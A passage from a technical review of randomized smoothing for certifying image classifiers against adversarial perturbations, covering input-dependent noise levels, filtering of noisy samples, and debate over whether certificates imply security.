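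For example, suppose a one-dimensional base model returns B between −0.1 and 0.3 and A everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 1, A gets 84 per cent of the vote, which gives a certified radius of 1.0. If the procedure picks σ = 0.25 at x = 0.1, B wins there with 58 per cent. The label has changed after the input moved by only 0.1, which is well inside the supposed radius.

In high dimensions, the argument fails even if σ varies only slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image, the length of the noise is about 55.4σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. Raising σ by 5 per cent increases the average length by 2.8σ, or nearly four standard deviations. A worst-case base model could return A for the shorter noise vectors and B for the longer ones, so a certificate that holds for every base model has to allow for a complete reversal of the vote. According to Sun and colleagues, *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent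 Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) showed that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary very little.

Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying the choice of σ as well. Their system uses two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses σ from a few values by a vote over copies of the image with fixed, heavy noise, and has its own certified radius within which no attack can change that choice. The second labels the image using the chosen σ. If an attack is shorter than both radii, σ stays the same and the ordinary theorem applies, so the smaller radius is valid for the whole system. The probabilities of error add up, so each classifier is allowed half of the total 0.1 per cent.

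The classifier that picks σ is trained on each image's certified radius at every candidate σ, computed with only 100 noisy copies to save time. Each image's training label gives every σ a weight that grows with its radius, instead of naming only the best one, because some wrong choices matter more than others. If the radii at three noise levels are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a wrong choice reduces the radius by only 0.1, but if they are 0, 1.6 and 0, it leaves the image with no certificate.

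On CIFAR-10, the system chose between σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Multiscale, an earlier method, picks the largest noise level that still yields a certificate. The entries are certified accuracies in per cent:

| Noise level | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for every image | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
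| σ = 1 for every image | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual randomized smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

Sun and colleagues report gains of 15.6 and 20.0 per cent at radii 0.5 and 0.75, but these are relative improvements over Multiscale and amount to about six percentage points each. The best fixed noise level for each radius does better than their dual system at every radius in the table except 2.0, even though only Multiscale and the dual system used fine-tuned networks. Without fine-tuning, the dual system was worse than the best fixed level at every radius shown.

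The result was similar on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, the dual system certified 60.6 per cent of images, compared with 64.4 per cent for a fixed σ of 0.5. At radius 2.0, it certified 17.0 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for a fixed σ of 1.

The system is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know how strong the attacks will be and wants one classifier that gives some protection at every radius. It took 22.6 seconds to certify an input, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. An engineer with a particular attack radius in mind is better off tuning a single σ.

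### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Another way to raise the vote share is to ignore noisy copies that look implausible or that the network classifies with low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this breaks the usual certificate. Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten copies and A gets 90 per cent of the rest. Then only 9 per cent of all copies are both kept and labelled A. The theorem limits how fast an attack can change that 9 per cent, but it does not directly limit changes in the 90 per cent, because an attack also changes how many copies pass the filter.

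In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the filter discards noisy copies between −1 and 1. Copies below −1 get label A, and copies above 1 get label B. At x = −0.1, A has 57.6 per cent of the remaining votes, which gives a radius of 0.19 under the usual formula. This radius is too large, because by symmetry the label changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away.

Counting the discarded copies in the denominator fixes the problem. At x = −0.1, 18.4 per cent of all copies are kept and labelled A, and 13.6 per cent are kept and labelled B. With these shares, the formula (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) gives exactly 0.1. The correction needs no extra runs of the network and works for any fixed filter.

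The invalid shortcut can greatly exaggerate robustness. Khilji and colleagues tested published smoothing code that discards noisy copies on which the network is less than 90 per cent confident. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the code gave a certified accuracy of 60.1 per cent, but the correct calculation gave 32.0 per cent, less than the 39.2 per cent for the same network with no filter. For 12 of 128 images selected in advance, they also found changes smaller than the claimed radius that flipped the filtered classifier's label, and confirmed them with fresh samples.

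The ordinary formula remains valid if the set of inputs a filter accepts is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A filter that accepts only noisy copies with every pixel value between 0 and 1 meets this condition, but with thousands of pixels it would discard nearly every copy. Clipping the values to that range instead always keeps the formula valid, because it discards nothing and becomes part of the base model.

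For certain other filters, bounding the spread of the accepted copies allows a certificate based on Rényi divergence, which Li and colleagues used in 2018. With one such filter, this method correctly certified 892 of 2,000 test images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 when the discarded copies stayed in the denominator. Smoothing without a filter certified 948, and discarding copies never did better in these experiments.

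### Whether certificates make a system secure

Higher certified accuracy is useful only if it protects a real system. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even reduce it.

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that a certificate only shows that nearby inputs get the same label. The label may be wrong, and the input may already have been attacked. A useless classifier that gave one label 75 per cent of the vote for every possible input would still certify all of them, with a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5. Someone who reads "certified" as "safe" could drop other precautions, which they call security theatre.

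Published radii can help an attacker by showing where not to search. A certificate also covers only one kind of change, and an attacker can choose another, such as rotating the image. Researchers test mostly on a few standard image datasets, and a radius of 2 on those may mean something quite different on an engineer's own data.

Cullen and colleagues accept in principle the objection that partial protection is better than none, but answer that the word "guarantee" will lead users to expect too much. They also respond to the objection that today's certificates are meant for specialists, arguing that people without technical training will eventually rely on certificates too.

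The definition of certified accuracy provides a stronger reply, because an image counts only if its label is both correct and stable. The useless constant classifier would score no better than its accuracy on clean data. If a system has a certified accuracy of 74 per cent at radius 0.5, then on similar images no attacker limited to that radius can push its accuracy below about 74 per cent, apart from sampling error and abstentions. This limit holds even though nobody knows which individual labels are right.

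Certificates also help with images that may already have been altered. As in the earlier example of a received image, if the radius is larger than the attacker's limit, no attack can have changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction stays constant when the attacker's limit is known, so their claim that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable, usable information goes too far.

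Their case now rests only on the assumed limit on the attacker. A hospital that controls its scanners and storage might reasonably assume that any tampering is slight, but a website that accepts photographs from strangers cannot, because the sender can change any number of pixels by any amount that a person would overlook. On a 224 by 224 photograph, changing every pixel by one brightness level gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.5. In their best ImageNet result, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify only 56 per cent of images at that radius.
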